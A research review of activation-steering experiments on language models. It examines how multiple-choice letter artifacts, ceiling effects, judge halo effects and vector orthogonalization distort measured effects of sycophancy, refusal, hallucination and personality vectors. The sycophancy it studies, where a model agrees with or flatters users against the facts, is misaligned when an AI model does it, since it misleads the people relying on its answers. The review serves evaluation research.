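Asking for words instead of letters leaves a similar problem, because a vector can pass the test by pushing toward a word. With the labels written out, the NormBank vectors raised the intended word by 2.85. But a vector that Gao and colleagues computed from the label words alone, without any scenario, raised it by 2.62. They also replaced the letters with made-up words such as "wug", whose meanings the prompt explained. The original vectors still favored the intended label in every model, which fits the estimate that meaning accounted for a real but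 minor part of the effect.

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people rate morally as bad, ok or good, the meaning effect averaged over the four models was larger than the letter effect in all five reassignments. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a probability scale. It isn't clear why the meaning effect was larger. The actions in these pairs differ in more than one detail, so the vectors may contain more information related to the judgment. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because the experimenters used earlier layers in three of the four models, and on NormBank the meaning effect was also larger at the earliest layer they tested.

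Changing how the vector was built also reduced the letter preference. Averaging vectors from all six assignments made the effect of meaning larger than the effect of letters in three models, though letters kept a small advantage in Mistral-7B. On the test with the original letters, this balanced vector had an effect of 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the ordinary vector. With the labels written out, the balanced vector had the larger effect, 3.91 compared with 2.85. An experimenter who compared the two only on the original test would have preferred the ordinary vector, even though it mostly pushed letters.

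### A push toward "Agree"

Balancing the answer letters doesn't prevent every false result. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using sycophancy vectors for three openly documented models. In their questions, a user states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two answers. "A" was the sycophantic choice in exactly half of the 450 questions used to build each vector and half of the 300 test questions.

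SmolLM3, the smallest of the three models, gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.83 without steering. Adding the vector at full strength lowered this probability to 0.65, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.57. If the vector simply controlled sycophancy, adding and subtracting it should have moved the probability in opposite directions.

Adding the vector raised the log probability of "A" relative to "B" by 3.53 on average. But in 200 of the test questions, "A" stood for "Agree" and "B" for "Disagree", so the vector could have been favoring either the letter or agreement. When Yang and colleagues swapped the options and steered again, the change was −1.41, so the vector now favored "B", which stood for "Agree".

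If the effects of letter and content are additive, the content contributed about (3.53 + 1.41)/2 ≈ 2.5 and the letter about (3.53 − 1.41)/2 ≈ 1.1. The vector mostly pushed the model toward agreeing with the statement in the question, even when the user had rejected that statement and "Disagree" was the sycophantic answer. The other two models didn't show such a clear reversal. After the flip, the push fell from 1.09 to 0.12 in OLMo 3 and from −0.22 to −1.49 in Tülu 3.

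A push toward one letter cancels out in a balanced test only if it is equally strong on both halves. The averages that Yang and colleagues report imply that adding the vector pushed SmolLM3 toward "A" by 1.6 where "A" was the sycophantic answer and by 5.4 where "B" was. The model already strongly favored the sycophantic answer, so a push toward that answer had less effect than a push away from it. Subtracting the vector pushed the model toward "B", again more strongly where "B" was not the sycophantic answer. The score therefore fell whichever way they steered, which looks like a loss of sycophancy in both cases.

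The same thing can happen with any behavior that a model already shows strongly, whatever behavior the vector is for. Running the test with both signs of the coefficient helps to catch it. If the measured behavior falls with both signs, it probably has no directional link to the vector. Steering only the assistant's turn, and not the user's question, nearly removed the letter push in SmolLM3 and left small changes in the expected directions, from 0.83 up to 0.84 and down to 0.82.

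The vector worked much better in open-ended answers. Adding it at full strength raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score from an LLM judge by 26.5 points, from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, while random vectors of the same size raised it by 4.0 points on average. But the 20 prompts all ask the model to confirm a dubious opinion or plan, praise weak work or accept a false belief, such as that the tongue has separate zones for different tastes. Agreeing is sycophantic in every case, so without prompts in which the user is right, the test can't distinguish sycophancy from a general tendency to agree.

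### Multiple choice and free text

Researchers had raised doubts about tests of steering before these experiments. According to a summary by Gao and colleagues, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Itamar Pres and colleagues, stressed tasks with matching contexts, measures that take likelihoods into account, standardized comparisons and explicit baselines. Work in 2026 shows how far multiple-choice results can differ from what a steered model writes.

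Gao and colleagues re-tested three Llama 2 vectors, for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. The hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect when the letters A and B were swapped in the questions, so a letter preference doesn't explain those multiple-choice gains. They then used the study's open-ended prompts and had three LLM judges from different companies score the answers from 0 to 10.

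| Vector added | Llama 2 Chat model | Change on A/B questions | Change in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |

The two columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the pattern is comparable. The refusal vector did about as well as the hallucination vector on A/B questions but had no clear effect in free text. The sycophancy vector had no useful effect on A/B questions but made the smaller model's writing more sycophantic. Of the six free-text changes, only the rise in hallucination in the larger model and the rise in sycophancy in the smaller one were clearly different from zero. The judges probably didn't cause these differences, because their scores on 180 answers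 had a 0.93 correlation with scores from people who didn't know the steering condition.

The prompts may partly explain why steering showed no effect on refusal. Scores from GPT-5.1, one of the judges, changed by an average of exactly 0.00, with an uncertainty interval of zero width. That happens when steering leaves every score unchanged, as it would if Llama 2 already fully refused some prompts and fully answered the rest.

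Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made a similar comparison that included newer models. He built vectors in four models for the same seven behaviors as the 2023 study, then used two-choice questions to choose the layer and coefficient. For the free-text test, he used settings chosen to keep losses on three general capability tests within 3 percentage points. Across all the settings he selected, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, so overfitting to particular questions can't explain much of the free-text results.

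An LLM judge scored the free-text answers from 0 to 4 without being told which came from a steered model. Each behavior had 24 prompts, and the table gives averages over the four models.

| Measured behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy went up and down as intended. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it didn't increase refusal, even though the unsteered score of 2.62 left room for an increase. Hallucination rose by about the same amount whether Raj added or subtracted its vector, so the result would have looked like a success if he had only added it. A general loss of quality is a plausible cause, because the same settings also made ordinary text harder for the models to predict and lowered their average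 accuracy on school mathematics problems by 10 percentage points. He didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences may not be reliable.

Both experiments show that adding a refusal vector can work on multiple-choice questions without making the model more likely to refuse in free text, and that sycophancy vectors can work in free text. These results don't support treating multiple-choice effects as either an upper or a lower limit on free-text effects.

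### What carries over to spillover

These results are mostly about the steered behavior. How much they say about spillover depends on the cause of each error.

The letter problem applies most directly to spillover. A push toward "C" can occur whatever the question is about, so it can affect a lettered test of any behavior. A different layout may weaken the push, as the switch to X, Y and Z did, but tests of different behaviors often share one layout. Spillover results are also more vulnerable to this problem than intended changes are, because spillover effects are smaller. Raj steered each of the seven behaviors and measured the other six with two-choice questions. The probability of the measured answer changed by an average of only 0.006 to 0.016 at most depths and 0.036 at the peak, compared with about 0.12 for the intended changes. This comparison is rough because the steering strengths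 differed. Still, a letter artifact of 0.02 would be small next to an intended change of 0.12 but could account for an entire spillover result.

Errors near a ceiling also carry over, because they depend on how strongly the model already prefers an answer. A vector that pushes toward "Agree" would affect a balanced test of corrigibility in the same way if the unsteered model already strongly favored the corrigible answers.

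The gap between multiple choice and free text gives weaker guidance. A vector built from activations at an answer letter comes from the same format as every A/B test, so some links between behaviors may appear only in that format. But the sycophancy results show an effect in free text that the lettered test misses. Spillover measured by multiple choice therefore can't be corrected by a fixed amount to estimate spillover in free text.

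None of this shows how much of the published spillover is false. Ong and colleagues and Pan and colleagues scored free text, so the letter problem doesn't apply to their measurements. To answer the question directly, researchers would have to measure the same cross-effect matrix twice with the same vectors, once in free text and once with lettered questions under several answer encodings. Gao, Yang and Raj don't report such a comparison.

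### How a test hides spillover

A two-choice test can also miss spillover, because a one-letter answer has no tone, length or hedging. If a corrigibility vector makes a model's replies curt, the model may still choose the polite option in an A/B test of politeness. Raj found a more severe failure that two-choice questions could not show. Some steered answers did not finish even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. He had to drop 12 of 288 sets of matched answers for this reason, all from Llama 3.1. Seven involved subtracting the refusal vector and five involved adding the hallucination vector.

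A test can detect spillover only if its prompts give the behavior a chance to appear. A model asked for the boiling point of water has little opportunity to flatter, so a test made up of such questions would show no spillover to flattery from any vector. The score must also have room to change. If a model already refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, a vector that makes it more cautious can add at most two refusals. Borderline requests, of which the unsteered model refuses about half, would reveal a change in either direction.

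Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose an unsteered model affirms 90% of true claims and rejects 60% of false ones. Subtracting a sycophancy vector makes it more skeptical, and the figures become 70% and 80%. If the test contains equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy is 75% before and after. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that the vector had no effect on factual answers, although the model now denies three times as many true claims.

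Averaging over models causes the same problem. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, vectors built from a set of logical-inference questions favored letters over meaning by 1.27 to 3.09 in three models, but favored meaning by 1.97 in Qwen2.5-7B. The average, about 1.26 in favor of letters, hides Qwen's opposite result.

One remedy is to split the questions into groups before looking at the results and report each group separately. Another is to average the size of each question's change, ignoring its sign. This average is above zero even for a vector with no systematic effect, because steering in any direction disturbs the answers a little. The experimenter therefore has to compare it with the same average for random vectors of equal length.

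### When one judge scores many traits

Free text avoids the problem with letters but makes the result depend on a judge. When a judge scores the same answer for warmth, honesty and competence, one overall impression might influence all three scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters.

Even a weak halo effect could produce many false links in a cross-effect matrix. Suppose a vector makes answers ruder and lowers their politeness score by 2 points. If 10% of that change carries over to the judge's other scores, the scores for ten unrelated traits each fall by 0.2 points, which is about the size of the median significant effect in the study by Ong and colleagues. The usual checks for spillover would not remove these false effects, because they would be consistent across prompts and larger than the effects of a random vector that doesn't change politeness.

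There is no direct evidence on how large this carry-over is in steering experiments. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose judge rated sycophancy and coherence in a single reply. When steering raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score by 26.5 points, its coherence score fell by only 2.0. This is evidence against a large carry-over between those two scores. But coherence was already near 90 out of 100, and it is probably easier to separate from sycophancy than honesty or empathy is.

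Gao and colleagues, like Raj, asked their judges about one behavior at a time. This prevents a judge from adjusting one score to match another it has just given, but the same overall impression of the text can still affect each score. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out this halo effect either, because two judges and the people who check them may all react to rudeness in the same way.

An experimenter could measure the carry-over without steering by adding a rude sentence to each of a set of correct answers, without changing the facts. If the judge then gives lower accuracy scores, the difference is carry-over from tone. The experimenter could also have the judge score the same texts with all traits in one request, then with a separate request for each trait. Comparing the results would show how much of the carry-over comes from joint scoring.

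## What a sycophancy vector also changes

The idea that sycophancy steering affects factual accuracy goes back to two blog posts from the summer of 2023, before the Llama 2 study by Panickssery and colleagues. One of them, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, describes a vector built from 5,000 pairs of answers to Anthropic's opinion questions and applied to the base Llama 2 7B model. Adding the vector lowered the model's scores on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it raised them. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered "of course, China" with the vector added. With the vector subtracted, it called the origin a mystery, which is closer to the reference answer.

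The follow-up post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, repeated the test on the chat version of the model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each scored the answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, and truthfulness fell as the author added more of the vector.

### A shared mechanism or a push toward agreement

The first post distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In "opinion sycophancy", the model agrees with the user on a question that has no correct answer. In "dishonest sycophancy", it repeats a false claim that it has the knowledge to reject. The vector came only from opinion questions, so its contrast data contained no information about which factual claims are true. Steering with it still changed the model's accuracy on factual questions, and the author concluded that the two kinds share a cause.

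The proposed cause is that the model has one general account of the facts and a representation of what particular people believe. Sycophancy steering would change how much the model relies on each. If the model stored many world views with none marked as the most accurate, we would not expect a vector built from political opinions to move it toward or away from the truth in general. The second post goes further and suggests a "high-level node" that selects between pleasing the user and describing reality.

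However, the vector may only encode agreement. In the first post's example pair, a user says that private firms have too much influence over language research. The sycophantic text ends with the letter for "Agree", and the other with the letter for "Disagree". Because TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, a less agreeable model could score better on it without being any more truthful.

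Some of the evidence in the posts fits either explanation, including the author's finding that the vector pointed toward words such as "sycophancy" and "agree" and away from "truth" and "honesty". One example fits the shared mechanism better because the question contains no claim to agree with. When the chat model was asked whether it would rather be right or liked, its unsteered answer favored being liked, but its answer with the vector subtracted favored honesty. This is a single example, however, and neither post includes the comparison with random vectors that one commenter suggested.

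The two explanations predict different responses to true claims. Subtracting an agreement vector should make the model less willing to affirm them, while a shift toward describing reality should not. The second post reports occasional factual errors from "a correlated increase in disagreeableness", but its example is weak because the model denied that all positive numbers are positive both with the vector subtracted and without steering.

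### Asking about both sides

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested true claims directly. He wrote 25 topics, each with two opposed positions, and presented each position to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the user's own view. The prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation and asked it to answer YES or NO and then explain. Six topics were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, and seven were more contested opinions, such as remote versus office work. Six were common misconceptions, and six were well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

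Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with both positions more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified. For example, the model nearly always agreed that cats are better pets than dogs, and nearly always agreed that dogs are better pets than cats. Asking about only one side would have misclassified some topics. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it was expressing a fairly stable preference rather than flattering the user.

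He then subtracted the mean for the agreeing cases from the mean for the disagreeing cases and added the resulting vector at layer 8 with a coefficient of 2. This is equivalent to subtracting an "agreement" vector. He sampled 20 answers per statement.

| Statements | Agreement before steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic topics, both sides | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| Correct facts, in the matched comparison | 95.7% | 14.3% |
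| Correct facts, whole category | about 89% | 20% |
| False versions of the same facts | under 6% each | none |

Buchan doesn't explain why the reduction for correct facts is 14.3% in one place and 20% in another, but his baseline rates suggest an answer. The model agreed only 55% of the time that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time. Without that statement, the other five average exactly 95.7%, so the smaller figure probably leaves it out. The two reductions then imply that the dinosaur statement lost most of its agreement, which suggests that steering does the most damage to facts about which the model is already unsure. (The baseline rates for the sycophantic statements average 89.9%, not 93.2%, so that figure may come from a different selection or run.)

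The last row of the table shows a floor effect, in which a score starts so close to zero that it has no room to fall. An ordinary sycophancy test checks whether the model endorses a user's false claim. This model almost never endorsed the false versions of the hard facts, with or without steering. Because the damage appeared only on the true versions, an experimenter who tested just the false ones and the opinions would have seen sycophancy collapse while the factual answers stayed the same, and would have concluded that the vector was precise.

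The vector also did harm where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Buchan tested it at a coefficient of 1 on three sycophantic topics and three correct facts, using two further prompts, one with no persona and one that cast the model as an expert giving an honest assessment.

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
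| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

Under the neutral prompt, the model was barely flattering anyone, so the 30-point loss on correct facts can't be a by-product of reduced flattery. Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement. But each percentage for the facts comes from only about 30 answers, so the difference between the casual and neutral prompts is roughly eight answers, all about the same three statements.

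### Why opinions fell further than facts

After rejecting two alternatives, Buchan was left with the possibility that the vector pushes the model toward disagreement but reduces some kinds of agreement less than others. He rejected the idea that it affects only sycophancy because agreement with correct facts also fell, and the idea that it reduces all agreement uniformly because agreement on sycophantic topics fell much further than agreement with facts, from a similar starting point.

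The case against a uniform push is weaker than it looks, because percentages near 100 can be almost the same even when the odds behind them are very different. Suppose steering divides the odds of a YES by 150 for every statement. Before steering, a statement with odds of 19 to 1 (95%) and one with odds of 10,000 to 1 would both look almost certain in 20 sampled answers. After steering, the first drops to about 11% and the second only to about 98.5%. Comparing the probabilities of YES and NO directly would show whether the push was uniform, but Buchan reports only sampled answers.

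He could also predict which topics steering would change by taking the lower of each topic's two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This number had a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the steering effect, and of 0.84 on 12 new topics. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because if the effect for each topic is an average over both sides, a topic with one side already at zero has less agreement to lose. One new topic didn't fit. The model agreed both that zoos are unethical (73%) and that they are ethical (87%), but steering reduced its agreement by 24% instead of the predicted 72%.

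### Separate subspaces

Buchan next asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. He collected layer-8 activations from cases where the model agreed on sycophantic topics and cases where it agreed with correct facts. For each group, he found the ten directions along which the activations varied most. The overlap between the two sets was 0.153, where 1 means they span the same space and 0 means they are at right angles. When he mixed the activations and split them at random, the overlap averaged 0.317.

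The steering vector, however, lay about equally in both spaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic directions and 33% in the factual ones. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but steering with this vector can't separate them.

A simpler explanation for the low overlap is that the two groups cover different subjects. One consists mostly of statements about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other of statements about science and history. A random split puts all of these subjects in both halves, so it would show more overlap even if the model had no separate representation of sycophantic agreement. A fairer comparison would split the statements by topic, for example by comparing some sycophantic topics with others. The factual group also comes from only six statements. The equal projections are easier to interpret, since they rule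 out the simple idea that opinions fell further because the vector pointed mainly into their space.

### How much the construction decided

Buchan acknowledges that a vector made from agreeing and disagreeing cases will contain some general agreement. By the formula derived earlier for unwanted features, the vector should contain all of the general agreement, because agreement is present in every example on one side and absent from every example on the other. Sycophancy is present in only some of the agreeing examples. Judging by the baseline rates for all 25 topics, about 44% of the agreeing answers came from sycophantic topics and 19% from correct facts. Buchan used only some of these topics to build the vector, but the method did not treat the two kinds of agreement differently.

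Some loss of factual agreement was therefore to be expected, but its size and the large gap between opinions and facts were not. Because the vector targeted both sycophancy and factual agreement, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the two are linked in models. It does show what can happen when someone mistakes an "agree minus disagree" vector for a sycophancy vector. It also weakens the 2023 argument, because a vector that lowers agreement in general can reduce sycophancy and still appear to improve honesty on a test of false claims.

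On a subset of the statements, a random vector produced a difference of 7.3% between sycophantic and factual items, compared with 74.6% for the sycophancy vector. This shows that the difference depends on the vector's direction. But Buchan doesn't report how much the random vector lowered factual agreement, so it is unclear how much of the 14.3% is specific to the sycophancy vector.

The evidence also comes from one compressed 8-billion-parameter model. Buchan tried Mistral-7B-Instruct too, but the vector lowered its agreement on sycophantic topics only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

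### Splitting sycophancy into parts

A better contrast would include true claims on both sides of the question. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly. In each, the user proposes a right or wrong answer. The paper counts repeating a wrong answer as sycophantic agreement and repeating a right one as genuine agreement. The team created a third behavior by adding exaggerated praise of the user to some replies, whether or not the user was right.

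They computed a separate difference in means for each behavior. For sycophantic agreement, the examples without the behavior include genuine agreement, so subtracting their mean cancels some of the general agreement. This can't happen in Buchan's vector. The table shows how much each vector changed its own behavior and the more affected of the other two, in percentage points averaged over layers.

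| Model | Steered behavior | Own change | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These results seem to contradict Buchan's, but floor and ceiling effects could produce much of the apparent precision. Without steering, the model agreed with nearly every right answer and almost no wrong ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added the vector for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. Even if both vectors were the same general push toward agreeing, they would look independent in this test. Adding the vector would make the model accept more wrong answers, but its acceptance of right answers was already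 near the maximum and could hardly rise. Subtracting it would make the model reject right answers, but its acceptance of wrong ones was already near zero and could hardly fall.

Their harder tests are more informative about the two kinds of agreement. In one, the model agreed with a user's misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, so that score could move either way. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the more affected of the other two behaviors. However, genuine agreement started at only 6.2%, so it had little room to fall. In another test, a user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. If the two vectors shared an effect on agreement, both would have changed when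 the model gave in. The vectors had more similar effects (0.14 and 0.10) on the number of times the model changed its stance in the same conversations.

The definitions also confound the type of agreement with truth, since sycophantic agreement always involves stating something false and genuine agreement something true. The vectors may therefore differ because one pushes the model toward false statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to dishonesty.

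The choice of layer may partly explain the disagreement with Buchan. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (a cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07). Buchan steered at layer 8 of a 32-layer model, possibly before the two directions diverge. This can't be the whole explanation, because he found the same lack of precision at layer 16. At layer 24, his vector had almost no effect. Neither study tested whether better contrast data solves the problem, which could be done by subtracting a vector like the one for sycophantic agreement and testing the model on Buchan's paired statements.

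### Vectors that were never meant for sycophancy

A vector built for another purpose can reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared three vectors from an existing library of roles with a dedicated sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 pairs of answers. Each role vector is the difference between the model's mean activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant self. They tested the vectors on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion, and showed each question with its two options in both orders.

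The main score is the log probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion, minus that of the other answer. The table gives the change in this score and, in parentheses, the percentage-point change in how often the model preferred the matching answer.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
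| Devil's advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

Averaged over the three roles, the change in the main score was 68% as large as the dedicated vector's in Gemma and 98% as large in Qwen. These percentages depend heavily on the measure, since counting the answers that changed gives about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. The Qwen result is also less specific, because random vectors of the same size lowered the score by 0.76 on average, though their effects varied widely.

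The role vectors pointed in different directions from the dedicated sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. So more than one direction can reduce sycophancy, and finding one that works doesn't show that it is the model's own "sycophancy direction". Kelkar and colleagues caution that different directions could still act through the same mechanism in later layers.

The drop in sycophancy is a side effect of a skeptic vector, though part of it follows from the meaning of the role, since a devil's advocate is supposed to argue against whatever the other person believes. However, a role's name does not reliably predict how its vector will affect sycophancy. Vectors for agreeable roles such as peacekeeper and collaborator did not reliably increase it. Steering toward "contrarian" reduced it in Gemma, but in Qwen the team had to steer *away* from the role to reduce it.

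Kelkar and colleagues also checked Qwen's answers to eight true and eight false factual claims. The correct fact appeared in all 16 answers under the skeptic, judge and dedicated vectors, as it did without steering. Under the devil's advocate vector, three answers were unclear. These effects are milder than Buchan's result, perhaps because the dedicated vector came from pairs labeled as sycophantic or honest, or because the model was larger. But the tests measure different things, since an answer that opens by disagreeing with a true claim and then states the fact correctly would pass this check and could fail Buchan's. An AI system that had information about which vector had produced each answer did the grading, and no human checked its grades independently.

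### Politeness, warmth, hedging and confidence

Users would probably notice a change in tone before a change in accuracy, but direct measurements of tone under sycophancy steering are hard to find. Buchan counted agreement, and Kelkar and colleagues measured answer preferences and factual correctness, but neither study scored politeness, warmth, hedging or confidence.

The 2023 posts contain a few hints about what else the vector changes. After trying several layers by hand, the author listed "general agreeableness" among the things that changed. Adding the vector made the model enthusiastic about eating dessert at every meal, as in the earlier example. Subtracting it made the model write that it must "respectfully disagree". This second reply is less warm but still polite, so warmth and politeness need separate scores.

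The vector may also change how confident the model sounds. In three of the nine TruthfulQA examples in the first post, the model said "of course" before a doubtful or false answer when the vector was added. When it was subtracted, the model was more likely to mention uncertainty or correct the premise. But these are selected examples, and in several of them the right answer is that nobody knows. To separate caution from accuracy, a test would need questions with clear answers that the model knows. Ong and colleagues did measure how often models disclose uncertainty, but the link they highlight is with thoroughness.

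Praise is the trait closest to warmth that has been measured directly. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to the directions for both kinds of agreement (cosine similarity below 0.2), and that their agreement vectors didn't change how often the model praised the user in the multi-turn test. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, defines agreement as adopting the user's position and praise as rating the user or the user's work too highly. A reply can therefore be full of compliments and still reject the user's claim. Praise is only one part of warmth, though, since a model can be kind or patient without praising the user.

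Other work suggests a link between warmth and sycophancy but doesn't test it by steering. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a connection between sycophancy and perceived empathy, and warns that some qualities that make a model seem understanding may also make it sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes three forms of sycophancy, which would show up as warm compliance, enthusiastic flattery and hedged deference. If that is right, subtracting a sycophancy vector could make a model's wording more or less cautious, depending on which form was most common in the contrast data.

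Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for six personality traits in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion (which includes sociability and enthusiasm). It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, although the personality inventory they used associates flattery with low scores on that trait. These results are preliminary, because the team built each vector from 200 pairs of examples and reported only cosine similarities, with no steering. An enthusiastic writing style in both sets of examples could explain the similarity to extraversion, and Jain and colleagues say they need more varied language to separate the trait vectors.

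There is even less evidence about corrigibility, because none of these sycophancy studies steered it. They can't show whether a model that becomes more willing to accept correction also becomes more polite or less sure of its facts. Experiments that train a model to be warmer don't show this either, because they change its weights instead of adding a vector.

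## Overlap between vectors and what removing it achieves

Jain and colleagues compared their trait vectors only by cosine similarity. Treating that similarity as a sign of spillover assumes that when two vectors overlap, steering along one also steers partly along the other.

Suppose vectors a, for behavior A, and b, for behavior B, each have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.6. In two dimensions, they could be a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 0). A step of 1 along a moves the activation 0.6 along b. If behavior B depends only on the position along b, steering toward A has 60% of the effect on B that an equal step along b would have.

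The standard remedy is to subtract the overlapping part, called the projection, as Xenos and colleagues did with their planted topic:

v' = v − (v·b)b

With v = a, this gives a' = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). A step along a' doesn't move the activation along b. But a' has a length of only 0.8 and no longer points exactly along a. Moving the activation a full unit along a now takes a push of length 1.25 in the direction of a'. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the push would have to be 2.3 times as long as a push along a itself, with more risk of general damage to the text.

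### Why the second behavior can still change

The overlap calculation describes only one layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so adding a vector can cause changes there that comparing the two vectors would not show. A refusal vector might have no overlap with a politeness vector, but once the model starts to refuse, it may also apologize.

There may also be several directions that affect behavior B. The skeptic and judge vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy, though they were almost at right angles to the dedicated sycophancy vector. Another vector could therefore still change sycophancy through those directions after the dedicated vector's direction was removed from it.

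A third possibility is that b differs from the direction that later layers respond to when producing B, since a difference in means can contain more than the behavior itself. Suppose that direction is w = (0.8, −0.6). Steering with b still induces B, since w·b = 0.8. Steering with a has no effect on B, since w·a = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Removing the overlap gives w·a' = −0.48, so steering toward A now suppresses B.

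### Personality traits after orthogonalization

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) ran a test with real models. They built vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and other negative emotions). For each trait, they used texts labeled high or low in it to find directions in many layers, and combined these into one weighted average. They then orthogonalized the vectors in several ways, bringing them closer to right angles with each other.

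GPT-4o-mini rated the steered models' answers to a personality questionnaire on each of the five traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. The shift is the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted. The table averages the published results for Llama-3-8B over the five steered traits, ignoring signs.

| Treatment of the vectors | Largest cosine left | Intended shift | Largest unintended shift | Average unintended shift |
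|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.08 | 3.08 | – |
| Partial removal | 0.53 | 2.97 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| Full removal, all vectors at once | 0 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.18 |
| Full removal, one vector at a time | 0 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 1.61 |

With the overlap left in place, steering one trait changed some other trait just as much. Removing all overlap at once lowered the largest unintended shift by only 7%. In Mistral's Ministral-8B, that shift fell by about 15%, from 2.62 to 2.24.

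The one-at-a-time method keeps the first vector, removes the first from the second, removes both from the third, and so on. Bhandari and colleagues judge it harshly because it reversed the effects of the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors in Llama. But their diagnostics include a vector whose match with the original is −1.00, so only its sign changed. Matrix software can flip signs in this procedure, and the experimenter can flip them back. This method left the least spillover in both models, measured by the size of the effects. For agreeableness in Llama, the average unintended shift was 1.06, compared with 2.81 when the team orthogonalized all the vectors at once. The intended shift was also smaller, at 2.67 compared with 3.67.

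Both methods produce vectors at right angles, but one leaves more spillover, possibly because vectors at right angles can still share a feature. Suppose two trait vectors each contain equal amounts of their own trait and a pleasant tone, and that the two traits and the tone are at right angles to one another. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.71 along tone. After symmetric orthogonalization, which changes both equally, each still has a component of 0.58 along tone. Their dot product is zero only because each has also gained a negative component along the other's trait. The one-at-a-time method leaves the first vector's tone component at 0.71 and cuts the second's to 0.41. A confound present in all the labeled texts could therefore survive orthogonalization, and removing it would require an estimate of the confound itself, as in the planted-topic experiment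 by Xenos and colleagues.

After symmetric orthogonalization, steering Llama toward openness or agreeableness raised the other desirable traits and lowered neuroticism, while steering toward neuroticism lowered the other four. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that the relations among a model's trait directions closely match people's impressions of personality, with warmth and competence as the two main axes. The model may have learned a general idea of a likable or capable person from human writing. But a judge that had learned the same idea could also produce these shifts through the halo effect, by rating a response higher on other desirable traits because it shows one of them.

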